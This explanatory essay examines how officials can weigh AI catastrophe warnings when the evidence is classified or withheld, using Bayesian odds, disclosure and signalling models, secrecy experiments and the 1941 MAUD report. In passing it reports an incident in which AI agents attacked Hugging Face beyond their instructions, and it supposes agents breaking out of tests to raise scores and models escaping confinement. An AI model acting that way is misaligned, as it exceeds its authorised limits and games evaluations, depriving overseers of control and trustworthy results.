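# Convincing policymakers of AI catastrophe risk when the key evidence is withheld

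## What evidence is withheld, and from whom

Governments often make decisions about advanced AI using evidence that neither the public nor many of their own officials can read. In December 2026, for instance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies to strengthen their encryption because discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat", CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA did not specify the discoveries, as The Times of Israel noted in *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026).

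OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Some researchers, executives and legislators warn that these systems could cause deaths on a very large scale. A person might use one to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, or the system might act against human interests without anyone asking it to. To check such a warning, an outsider needs public specifics, the published methods, data and numbers behind it. Often there are none, and officials have to deal with withheld evidence, meaning evidence that exists, or that someone claims exists, but that its holder has classified, redacted or shown only in private. Several governments have set up safety institutes to test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but these institutes also withhold evidence.

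### What the evidence consists of

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it finds flaws in software, or how much further a novice gets on a biology task with the model than with the internet alone, which researchers call uplift. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests before release. Even the full results need careful reading. The Federation of American Scientists cautioned in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* that models do very well on some tasks and fail badly on others, and that success in a test environment often does not carry over into reliable performance outside it. An official who hears only that a model "passed" lacks the most important details: which tasks it was given, how many attempts it had, and how much human help it received.

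Intelligence about hostile actors covers which states or groups want to use AI for harm, or to steal it, and how far they have got. In one allegation that is public, a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" efforts to distil American models, which means training a copy on the original's outputs. The memo came up when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions in April 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. The intelligence behind the allegation is presumably still secret.

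In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. Blaze News, which relayed the story in *Too hot to handle* (2026), added that this did not mean anyone had exploited them. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing that month, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. If the official and Warner were describing the same exercise, as Blaze News assumed, only someone with the test report can say which description is right.

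Technical findings are sometimes withheld only briefly. In November 2026, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers some results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind newer forms of encryption, and published them soon afterwards (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*).

Incident logs record, command by command, what an AI system did when it went beyond its instructions. The developer that ran the system normally holds these logs, and outsiders tend to learn of the event from the developer's or victim's summary. In one such event in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios, in *The AI twilight zone*, described Washington as "already rattled" by the incident.

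Developers' staff also have evidence from models that nobody else can use yet. Axios pointed out that they use a new model for weeks before its release and see the first data from training its successors months ahead. Their warnings therefore often concern advances that neither the public nor the government can see. This evidence may be the least systematic of all, because an employee can watch a model do something alarming without having run a controlled test. The company would then have no report to release even if it wanted to.

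### Why its holders keep it back

Governments withhold some of this evidence by classifying it. President Obama set the current American rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The subject must also fall into one of eight categories, several of which fit AI evidence well, including vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may even classify a collection of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the individual facts do not, and an AI model could produce such a collection from published science.

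Officials can use the order to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. When a developer tests its own model for itself and the government does not own or control the results, officials cannot classify them, however dangerous they are, but they can if the company runs the same test for an agency.

Evidence may also be withheld because the information itself is dangerous, even when no government is involved. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One form is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Another is an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough for a competent reader to work out the details. Sometimes it helps just to know that a thing can be done,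 as with the first nuclear bomb. Material already in print can still create an attention hazard, because pointing out the most potent of a vast number of possible attacks spares an adversary from having to search for them.

Someone who warns officials in public can remove the data hazard by leaving out the sequence, but merely announcing that an AI model has made some attack feasible may still be an idea hazard. Silence can also be risky. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding it may conclude that it is worth having. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

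Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so calling a result an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it. His definition also covers only true information, so a developer that withholds a finding as an information hazard is assuming that the finding is true, which is what a sceptic wants to check.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold evidence. One is what Bostrom called an intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position. A developer that explains how it got a dangerous result from its model may reveal training or testing methods that competitors want. A company that expects a lawsuit or has promised a client confidentiality also has reasons for silence that have little to do with public safety.

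These reasons are very hard to tell apart from outside, because the reader sees only that information is missing. For example, an official could classify a report that a model found a way into a government network because it describes a vulnerability. The developer could withhold the same report to avoid helping attackers, to protect its methods, or to avoid embarrassment. Several of these reasons may apply at once.

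The classification rules offer some protection against abuse. Officials must mark a document with a concise reason for classifying it, and they may not classify it to conceal error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. But they may omit the reason if it would reveal more classified information, and the order's procedure for challenging a classification is for "authorized holders", people who can already read the document. A member of the public can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may then classify it for the first time, provided that it has not already released the contents and that its head, deputy head or a designated senior official directs the decision. None of these rules applies to a company that withholds its own results, citing safety.

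Suspicion is understandable. Axios wrote that critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. A reader can't tell from a redacted document whether those critics are right.

### Clearance, redaction and who sees what

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a given level, but the holder normally also has to show a "need to know" the contents of a particular document. Members of Congress need no clearance because their office entitles them to access, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. Their staff do need one. Each member of the House may have no more than two cleared aides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), and no aide in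 a member's personal office may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category with extra controls that covers much intelligence material. A representative can therefore leave a classified briefing on AI with nobody in her own office who is allowed to help her assess it.

Access depends on committees too. The House intelligence committee can give a non-member full access to its classified holdings, partial access, a briefing only, or nothing. It also decides whether the non-member may take notes or bring cleared staff, and it may restrict access at the request of the executive branch. The House Armed Services Committee is more open and lets any House member with a need to know ask to read its material. In some circumstances, the executive branch can report a covert operation to only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members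 of the two intelligence committees.

Redaction is the removal of passages from a document before its release. American agencies must mark which portions of a classified document are secret and, where practical, put them in a separate addendum so that more people can read the rest. A developer that redacts part of a safety report chooses the passages itself, within whatever law applies to it.

In the United States, access usually works out roughly like this:

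| Who | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results, incident logs and unreleased models | Intelligence about hostile actors; rivals' internal results |
| Safety institute | Models that developers submit; its own test results | Models and logs that developers do not submit |
| Executive agencies | Intelligence; flaws in government systems; what developers share in confidence | Developers' other internal records |
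| Intelligence committee members and party leaders | Classified briefings and notifications from the executive branch | Raw test data and logs, unless someone hands them over |
| Other lawmakers | Open hearings; classified material that a committee or the executive branch agrees to show them | The rest of what the committees hold |
| Public | Published reports, redacted documents, press accounts | Nearly everything above |

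The rules for testing AI models can be withheld as well as the results. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new process for overseeing advanced AI were confidential. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early October, Democrats were pressing the administration about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A lawmaker who cannot read the framework may not know what the tests are meant to measure, let alone how any model performed.

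### Evidence of misuse and evidence of misalignment

Most of the withheld evidence that has partly come to light is about how people could misuse AI systems, especially in biology or cyber attacks. The April sessions for House staff covered cyber threats to critical infrastructure, and the Mythos exercise dealt with weaknesses in government computers. At another briefing that month, Anews reported, members of Congress watched demonstrations of how models with their safeguards removed could help someone carry out a shooting or bombing.

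Misalignment is a different worry, in which a system pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. The fear is that a capable enough misaligned system would cause a catastrophe that no human wanted. In its advice to policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists lists accident, adversarial misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems as different kinds of risk.

Evidence about misuse does bear on misalignment, but only indirectly, by way of capability. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe by itself, it has to be able to do the damage, it has to set about doing it without being told to, and the people in charge have to fail to stop it. The probability of the whole is a product:

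P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(acts, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and acting)

A secret test in which a model breaks into secure networks at a tester's request is evidence about the first factor. If an official had put that factor at one half, conclusive proof would raise it to one and, with the other two factors unchanged, double her estimate of the overall risk. If she thought there was one chance in a thousand that a capable system would set out to do such damage, the test would give her no reason to change that estimate. She would learn more from a negative result, because a system that cannot do the damage cannot do it on its own initiative either.

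The factors overlap somewhat. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may also be good at escaping the computers that confine it, so the same test should also raise her estimate of the third factor, though it still provides little evidence about the second.

For the second factor, she would want logs of incidents in which a system attacked something nobody had told it to attack, and careful observations of how unreleased models behave when they believe no one is watching. Developers hold most of that material, so a security clearance alone does not give her access to it. Even if she saw the evidence, its meaning would be open to dispute. An agent that breaks out of a test to get a better score has disobeyed, but pursuing a high score is very different from trying to harm people, and researchers disagree about how strongly the first behavior indicates the second.

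Claims in public debate are often about this second kind of risk. Axios reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science, who leads research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put his personal odds of that happening within a decade at over 10%. Even an alarming result from a classified cyber test could not support a figure like that on its own. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that officials ask anyone who proposes a policy what evidence they are relying on and what kind of risk they are mainly worried about. The answers will sometimes show that a policy meant to prevent loss of control is based on evidence about hackers.

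## What can be inferred from evidence one has not seen

Suppose a developer tells an official that its newest model could help someone carry out a mass attack, and that it has proof it cannot show her. She at least knows that the developer is withholding something. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a government secret shallow when the public understands that officials are denying it particular information, and deep when a small group hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Nobody outside the group can reason about a deep secret, but the official can draw inferences about a shallow one because she knows who has spoken, who has kept quiet, and roughly what each of them stands to gain.

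### How far a warning should move her

She can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her mind. It is easiest to apply with odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

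Suppose a policymaker gives the threat a probability of 10% before the warning. She thinks a developer would issue such a warning with probability 0.8 if the threat were real and 0.4 if it were not, because companies make mistakes and sometimes gain from alarm. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. The warning has nearly doubled her estimate, but she should still think the threat is probably not real.

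A company's warning is evidence of danger only if the company is more likely to give it after finding something dangerous than after finding nothing. The common argument that a company would surely speak up if it had found something so dangerous addresses only the first of these probabilities. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has found such a danger, and an 80% chance that it would warn her if it had. If it would be just as likely to warn her after finding nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%. Silence from a developer that has tested its model is also evidence. If the chance of silence is 20% when the developer has found a danger and 60% when it hasn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.6 and her estimate falls to about 4%.

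Now a safety institute tests the model and confirms the threat. If the institute works independently, it might confirm a real threat with probability 0.9 and a nonexistent one with probability 0.1. If it relies on the developer's data, it will repeat many of the developer's mistakes, and might confirm a nonexistent threat with probability 0.6.

| What she hears (illustrative) | Probability if the threat is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
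|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer warns | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |
| The developer warns, and an independent tester confirms | 0.9 for the tester | 0.1 for the tester | 2 × 9 | 67% |
| The developer warns, and a tester using its data confirms | 0.9 for the tester | 0.6 for the tester | 2 × 1.5 | 25% |

Both testers announce the same conclusion and are equally good at recognising a real threat. They differ only in how often they would raise a false alarm when the developer has already raised one. An institute that tests the models developers choose to submit, with some help from those developers, probably falls between the two.

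She can make the same mistake with colleagues. Suppose five of them attend one closed briefing and each tells her it was convincing. If she counts these as five separate warnings, each with a ratio of 2, her odds rise to 32 to 9, or 78%. But if all five are repeating one presentation by one developer, she should stay close to 18%.

The weak point of the calculation is the source of its numbers. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) described the obvious way to check someone's judgment, which is to see whether, for example, generals win about 70% of the battles they give a 70% chance of success. He added that this is hard to do in national security because important events are rare, practitioners rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and the most important judgments are often classified. It is even harder for AI catastrophes, because there is no record of past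 ones to score a developer's warnings against.

So the 0.4 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. An official who thinks developers would raise a false alarm with probability 0.2 goes from 10% to 31% on hearing the warning, while one who puts that probability at 0.7 only goes to 11%. Critics who call these warnings "fear-based marketing" are in effect arguing for the higher figure. They can agree with the developers on everything else and still barely change their estimate.

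### Why silence counts against a sender who could speak

So far the official has treated the warning like an instrument reading, but the developer also chooses how much to show her. Milgrom (1981) studied this kind of choice in *Good News and Bad News*, using a model of a salesman and a buyer. The salesman earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can conceal data about his product or describe them vaguely, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom found that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

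In the case of warnings, the developer is the salesman, the official is the buyer, and the strength of her response is the quantity she buys. Suppose the strength of developers' evidence ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally common. If all developers kept quiet, the official would assume that each had evidence of average strength, 0.5. Every developer with stronger evidence would then do better to show it. Those still silent would average 0.25, so the ones above 0.25 would show their evidence too. This continues until every developer with any evidence has a reason to show it. Economists call this process unravelling, and by the end of it the official takes "we would rather not say" to mean "we have nothing". Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

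In his general proof, the salesman is vague only when vagueness earns him at least as much as candour would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overrate the product on average. If vagueness earned the salesman more than candour in some cases, it would therefore have to earn him less in others. He would have been candid in those cases, so vagueness never gains him anything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data, like an official in an hour-long briefing. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that nothing left out is stronger than the weakest item shown. This selection can greatly lower a likelihood ratio. Suppose a test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time. If the developer ran ten such tests and mentions only the worst result, a harmless model had a 65% chance of producing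 at least one alarm. Even if a dangerous model were certain to produce one, the ratio would be only about 1.5. An official who had heard of only one test might have put it at 9.

Milgrom's result holds only under demanding conditions. Communication must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is hiding something, so that in effect she can verify even his statement that he has told her everything he knows. This second condition fails when the evidence is a deep secret, and also when the official is unsure what a witness knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* showed that unravelling stops working once the listener has this doubt, because someone who declines to give details may be hiding weak evidence or may never have seen the evidence.

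### When some senders cannot disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts. He set aside proprietary information, meaning anything whose disclosure could change the firm's future earnings, because the reasons for withholding it are obvious. He argued that managers can withhold other information because investors cannot be sure they have any to release, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

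The same reasoning applies when a sender has evidence but a rule forbids showing it. Return to the illustrative scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the rule covers a share q of developers, whatever the strength of their evidence. The others are free to choose, and they keep quiet when their evidence is weaker than the value t that the official puts on silence. Silent developers are then of two kinds. The barred ones make up a share q of all developers and average ½. The free ones with weak evidence make up (1 − q)t and average t/2. If the official values silence correctly, t is the average over both groups:

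t = [q × ½ + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

This rearranges to (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q)

If the rule covers a quarter of developers, t is one third. Half of the silent developers are barred from disclosing, and the other half are hiding weak evidence. Because of the square root, even a rule that covers few developers does a good deal to protect those who stay silent. At 4% coverage, silence is still worth one sixth, compared with zero if there were no rule.

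In practice, the rule probably bars strong evidence more often than weak, since officials classify information according to the damage its release could do. Suppose it covers exactly the strongest quarter of the evidence. The barred developers' evidence now averages 0.875, and the same calculation gives silence a value of about 0.46, so the official should be less sceptical of silence than before. But more developers will also keep quiet by choice, because those who are free to speak and have evidence between 0.33 and 0.46 now do better by saying nothing.

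A bluffer with no evidence gains most from staying silent. If he had to show what he had, the policymaker would value it at zero, but silence gets him 0.46. He will also want to claim that his evidence is too dangerous to show. If the policymaker believed everyone who said so, she would value the claim at 0.875. Every developer who was free to show its evidence would then do better to make the claim instead, and the average strength of the evidence behind the claim would drop to 0.5. So she cannot give "we are not allowed to show you" more weight than silence as long as a bluffer can say it without penalty.

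She can solve this problem without seeing the evidence if someone she trusts can confirm that the developer is barred from disclosing it. Developers with a confirmed bar would be worth 0.875 to her, and unravelling would start again for the rest. In the United States, someone can check a classification marking in this way. But classification rules do not always cover a developer's own tests, and then "cannot" may only mean that the developer thinks disclosure is unwise. That judgment may well be right, but unless someone else reviews it, she has only the developer's word that the evidence exists and is hazardous.

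### Cheap talk and costly signals

Milgrom's salesman could withhold information but could not lie. In models of cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check any of it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* described these as the two extremes of a continuum. Sworn testimony falls between them because a false statement can lead to prosecution. An informal assurance that the evidence is solid is close to cheap talk.

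Cheap talk can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows the truth and a receiver whose action affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that these ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) cover the limiting cases. With common interests, the sender can reveal everything, and with directly opposed interests, the receiver learns nothing from what the sender says.

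Suppose that the severity of a threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The official wants her response to match the severity, and the developer wants a response 0.1 stronger than she does. For both of them, the harm from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. If she took precise figures at face value, the developer would overstate each one by 0.1. She would learn to discount them, and it would exaggerate further. At best, the developer can credibly report only whether the severity is below or above 0.3. She responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. If the developer wanted a response stronger than hers by 0.25 or more, she could learn nothing from what it said.

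When a developer is known to lean towards alarm, its reassurance narrows the severity to a range 0.3 wide, while its alarm leaves a range 0.7 wide. If the developer instead wants a weaker response than the policymaker does, its alarm is the more precise message. How much the policymaker can infer from either message therefore depends on which way developers lean, and people disagree about that. Strict rules would cost a developer money, but they might cost its smaller rivals more, which could give it a reason to favour such rules.

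A sender can also show sincerity by doing something that an insincere sender would not find worth copying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with an employer who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. In its example, poor workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. A level y of education costs a poor worker y and a good worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y* and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A good worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups because education costs poor workers more, even though it doesn't raise anyone's productivity.

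An expensive gesture is not enough by itself to show that a developer's warning is sincere. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million and loses it if a cleared inspector later finds that the evidence does not support the warning. Because inspectors make mistakes, a sincere developer would lose the deposit 10% of the time, while a bluffer would lose it 80% of the time. The expected cost is $10 million for the sincere developer and $80 million for the bluffer. If being believed is worth $50 million to each of them, only the sincere developer will make the deposit. If it is worth $200 million, both will, and the official learns nothing. Given what AI companies spend on development, the deposit might have to be very large to distinguish sincere developers from bluffers. Holding a product back from sale could also serve as a signal, but only if a bluffer would lose more by doing so than a sincere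 developer.

Signals can also be wasteful. If half of Spence's workers are good and the employer cannot tell which, he pays everyone 1.5. With signaling, even the good workers are left with less than 1.5 after paying for the required education, so everyone would prefer to have no signal.

A reputation for accuracy can also make a warning more credible, with less sacrifice by the person giving it. Spence noted that people who are often in a market may report accurately now so that others believe them later, and that those who appear only rarely rely on signalling costs instead. An intelligence agency that briefs the same committee every year has a reputation to protect. An employee who resigns and issues one warning has much less chance to build one, though the resignation may itself be costly. But a reputation for accuracy can form only if someone eventually compares the warnings with the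 facts, and while the evidence stays secret, a false warning may do no harm to the person who gave it.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

The official does not have to be convinced before she acts. Leaving aside complications such as aversion to risk, a measure is worth taking if

probability of the threat × loss the measure would avoid > cost of the measure

Dividing a measure's cost by the loss it would avoid gives the lowest probability of the threat being real at which the measure is worthwhile. Suppose two measures would each avoid a loss of 100 units if the threat is real. The first, perhaps a programme to patch government software faster, costs 5 units, so its threshold is 5%. The second, perhaps a halt to the release of a whole class of models, costs 50 units, so its threshold is 50%.

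| What she has heard (illustrative) | Her estimate | Take the 5% measure? | Take the 50% measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has tested its model and gives no warning | 4% | No | No |
| Nothing | 10% | Yes | No |
| The developer warns | 18% | Yes | No |
| A tester using the developer's data confirms | 25% | Yes | No |
| An independent tester confirms | 67% | Yes | Yes |

The cheap measure was worth taking before anyone warned the policymaker, so she can justify it without the secret evidence and without deciding whether the developer is honest. The case for the expensive measure depends heavily on whether the tester is independent.

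She can also calculate the value of an independent test. After the developer's warning, when she puts the probability of the threat at 18%, there is about a 25% chance that an independent tester would confirm it. If the tester did, she would take the expensive measure, with an expected gain of 67 − 50, or about 17 units. A 25% chance of that gain makes the test worth up to about 4 units to her. A test that relies on the developer's data has no value to her, at least for this decision, because neither result could raise her probability to 50%.

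The avoided loss is often as uncertain as the probability. If the halt would prevent only half of the damage, because developers elsewhere carried on, its threshold would rise from 50% to 100% and it would never be worth its cost. Taking the size of the loss from the same unseen evidence can also be a mistake. A developer that cannot persuade her that a threat is likely could instead say that it is a hundred times worse than she thought, which would cut the threshold for the cheap measure from 5% to 0.05%. Some threats are that large, and it would be wrong to ignore them because the number is suspiciously convenient, but a claim about size needs evidence as much as a claim about probability does.

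Someone who knows how sure a policymaker must be before she acts can also design the evidence to reach that threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start with a 30% probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. An incriminating result therefore leaves the judge thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and she convicts if she resolves the tie in the prosecutor's favour. She then convicts 60 people, only 30 of them guilty, even though the prosecutor reported every result honestly.

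A developer could do the same to an official who thinks a threat is 10% likely and would act at 50%. If the developer chose a test that flags every real threat and one in nine cases where there is no threat, she would act twice as often as there was a threat. She can protect herself by having someone else choose the test. Knowing the false-alarm rate helps less, since the judge knew hers and convicted anyway, but without it the official cannot tell whether an alarm should raise her estimate to 50%. That rate is also among the details that usually go unpublished when a test is secret.

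### How people react to the word "secret"

Few people reason like this when someone tells them that a document is classified. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on foreign policy judgments in which people treated secrecy as a sign of quality.

A June 2013 article about the research, reposted on an internet forum as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), described two of the experiments. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts had been classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were described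 as secret and 3.01 when the favourable facts were.

In the second experiment, 56 undergraduates read two real policy papers from the 1990s on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department's paper favoured intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers' explanation that they chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public.

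The effect was smaller for the two papers together. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives overall averages of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public. If the two groups of students were about the same size, these figures imply that the label made almost no difference to ratings of the State Department's paper. In the third experiment, which used only a Council document, participants again rated the document more highly when they believed it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

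The participants may not have been making a mistake. A commenter on Richey's post who signed as Dick Heuer asked what evidence there was that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper story on the same event. Richey reported that Travers and his co-authors accepted that secret information is sometimes better. In the experiments, the "secret" label was no guide to quality because the researchers had assigned it themselves, but the participants had no way of knowing that. In Bayesian terms, they treated the label as evidence of quality, with a likelihood ratio above 1. That is reasonable if agencies mostly classify good information, but less so if they classify almost everything.

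The experiments are also a limited guide to how officials would react. The second was small and used students. Friedman notes that research on bias in national security often relies on such "non-elite" samples. A person who handles classified papers every day may find the stamp less impressive. There seems to be no published replication. The participants could also read the material whose quality they were judging, so the results are more relevant to a lawmaker in a closed briefing than to one who hears only that proof exists.

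People who can see redactions in a document may react in the opposite way. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) ran two preregistered experiments on how redactions in official documents affect belief in a well-known conspiracy theory. According to Dartmouth's summary of the results (2016), heavily redacted documents may fuel such beliefs rather than debunk them.

An official who speaks anonymously reveals part of a secret without letting anyone check it, as the unnamed official who described the Mythos exercise to the Associated Press did. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examined such statements in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, and argued that they can raise support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding. None of these experiments concerned AI. But if the results carry over, lawmakers may put too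 much trust in a secret report on a model, while members of the public who receive the same report with half its lines blacked out may suspect a cover-up.

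## Three earlier decisions that rested on secret evidence

Governments have acted on secret evidence many times, and in some cases enough has now been made public to show whether the evidence was sound. In 1941 a secret British report helped persuade President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be feasible, which turned out to be correct. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2011 and 2012 a board of experts advised the US government on whether two papers about bird flu were too dangerous to publish. Its members disagreed even though they had the same papers and classified briefing.

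These three cases were picked for their different outcomes, so they cannot show how often secret evidence is right. The sample is also skewed towards decisions that mattered, because a secret warning that officials ignored and that came to nothing has probably left few traces. Even if the three had been drawn at random and one had proved sound, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sound evidence overall would run from about 1% to 91%. The cases are more useful for seeing how evidence reached decision-makers and who could check it on the way.

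### The MAUD report, 1941

Roosevelt had heard about the military uses of uranium two years earlier. In autumn 1939 Alexander Sachs, supported by a letter from Albert Einstein, urged him to encourage research. According to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the Army and Navy gave it $6,000 for materials in February 1940.

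The British offered a detailed study, which was much more than a warning from a famous scientist. They had set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and it reported in July 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought that a bomb could equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant to extract the material would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It set out the physics behind these figures and admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

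The British findings were nearly ignored in Washington. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Lyman Briggs, who headed the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The British physicists heard nothing back, so one of them, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States to find out why and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had meanwhile received a draft of the report through a liaison office in London.

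The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its concrete plans and to the standing of the scientists behind it, whom Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt all found credible. The Americans could also check the science themselves, because the discovery of fission and French measurements from 1939 suggesting that a chain reaction was possible were both in print. A good physicist could start from that work and see whether he reached the same answer as the British.

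Bush asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, under the physicist Arthur Compton, to do roughly that. Smyth called the two assessments "independent evaluations" because Bush and Conant had seen the British review but the Academy's committee had not. This is slightly generous, since Lawrence sat on the committee after hearing the British results from Oliphant, and an appendix to its report compares its own calculations with a secret British manuscript. Still, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) put the destructive effect of a given release of energy at about a tenth of a figure that had reached the committee from England, and explained that the committee had not seen the British calculation behind that figure and so could not judge its reliability.

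On the main question it agreed with the British. It called the prospect of a working bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The two groups' forecasts compare as follows with the outcome, which Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, describes:

| | MAUD Committee | National Academy of Sciences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bombs | Material ready by the end of 1943 | Three or four years, so late 1944 or 1945 | Summer 1945 |
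| Cost | About £5 million for the extraction plant | $50–100 million for the extraction plant, and about $30 million more | About $2 billion in all |

Both groups were right that a bomb was feasible but wrong about the cost by a factor of more than ten. The more cautious American forecast of the date was more accurate. Wellerstein adds that the British had underestimated how much fuel a bomb would need, and that German scientists had made more accurate predictions. This underestimate may therefore have made the secret evidence more persuasive.

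Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace on 9 October 1941, four weeks before Compton delivered the Academy's report. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he summarised the British findings, discussed the cost and duration of a project, and emphasised how uncertain these matters were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further authorisation. In late November Bush sent him the Academy's report, noting that it was more conservative than the British one, and Roosevelt returned it in January with a handwritten "OK". He approved a full production programme only later in 1942. In terms of the threshold calculation above, he took a cheap measure while the evidence was unconfirmed and delayed the expensive one until after the check.

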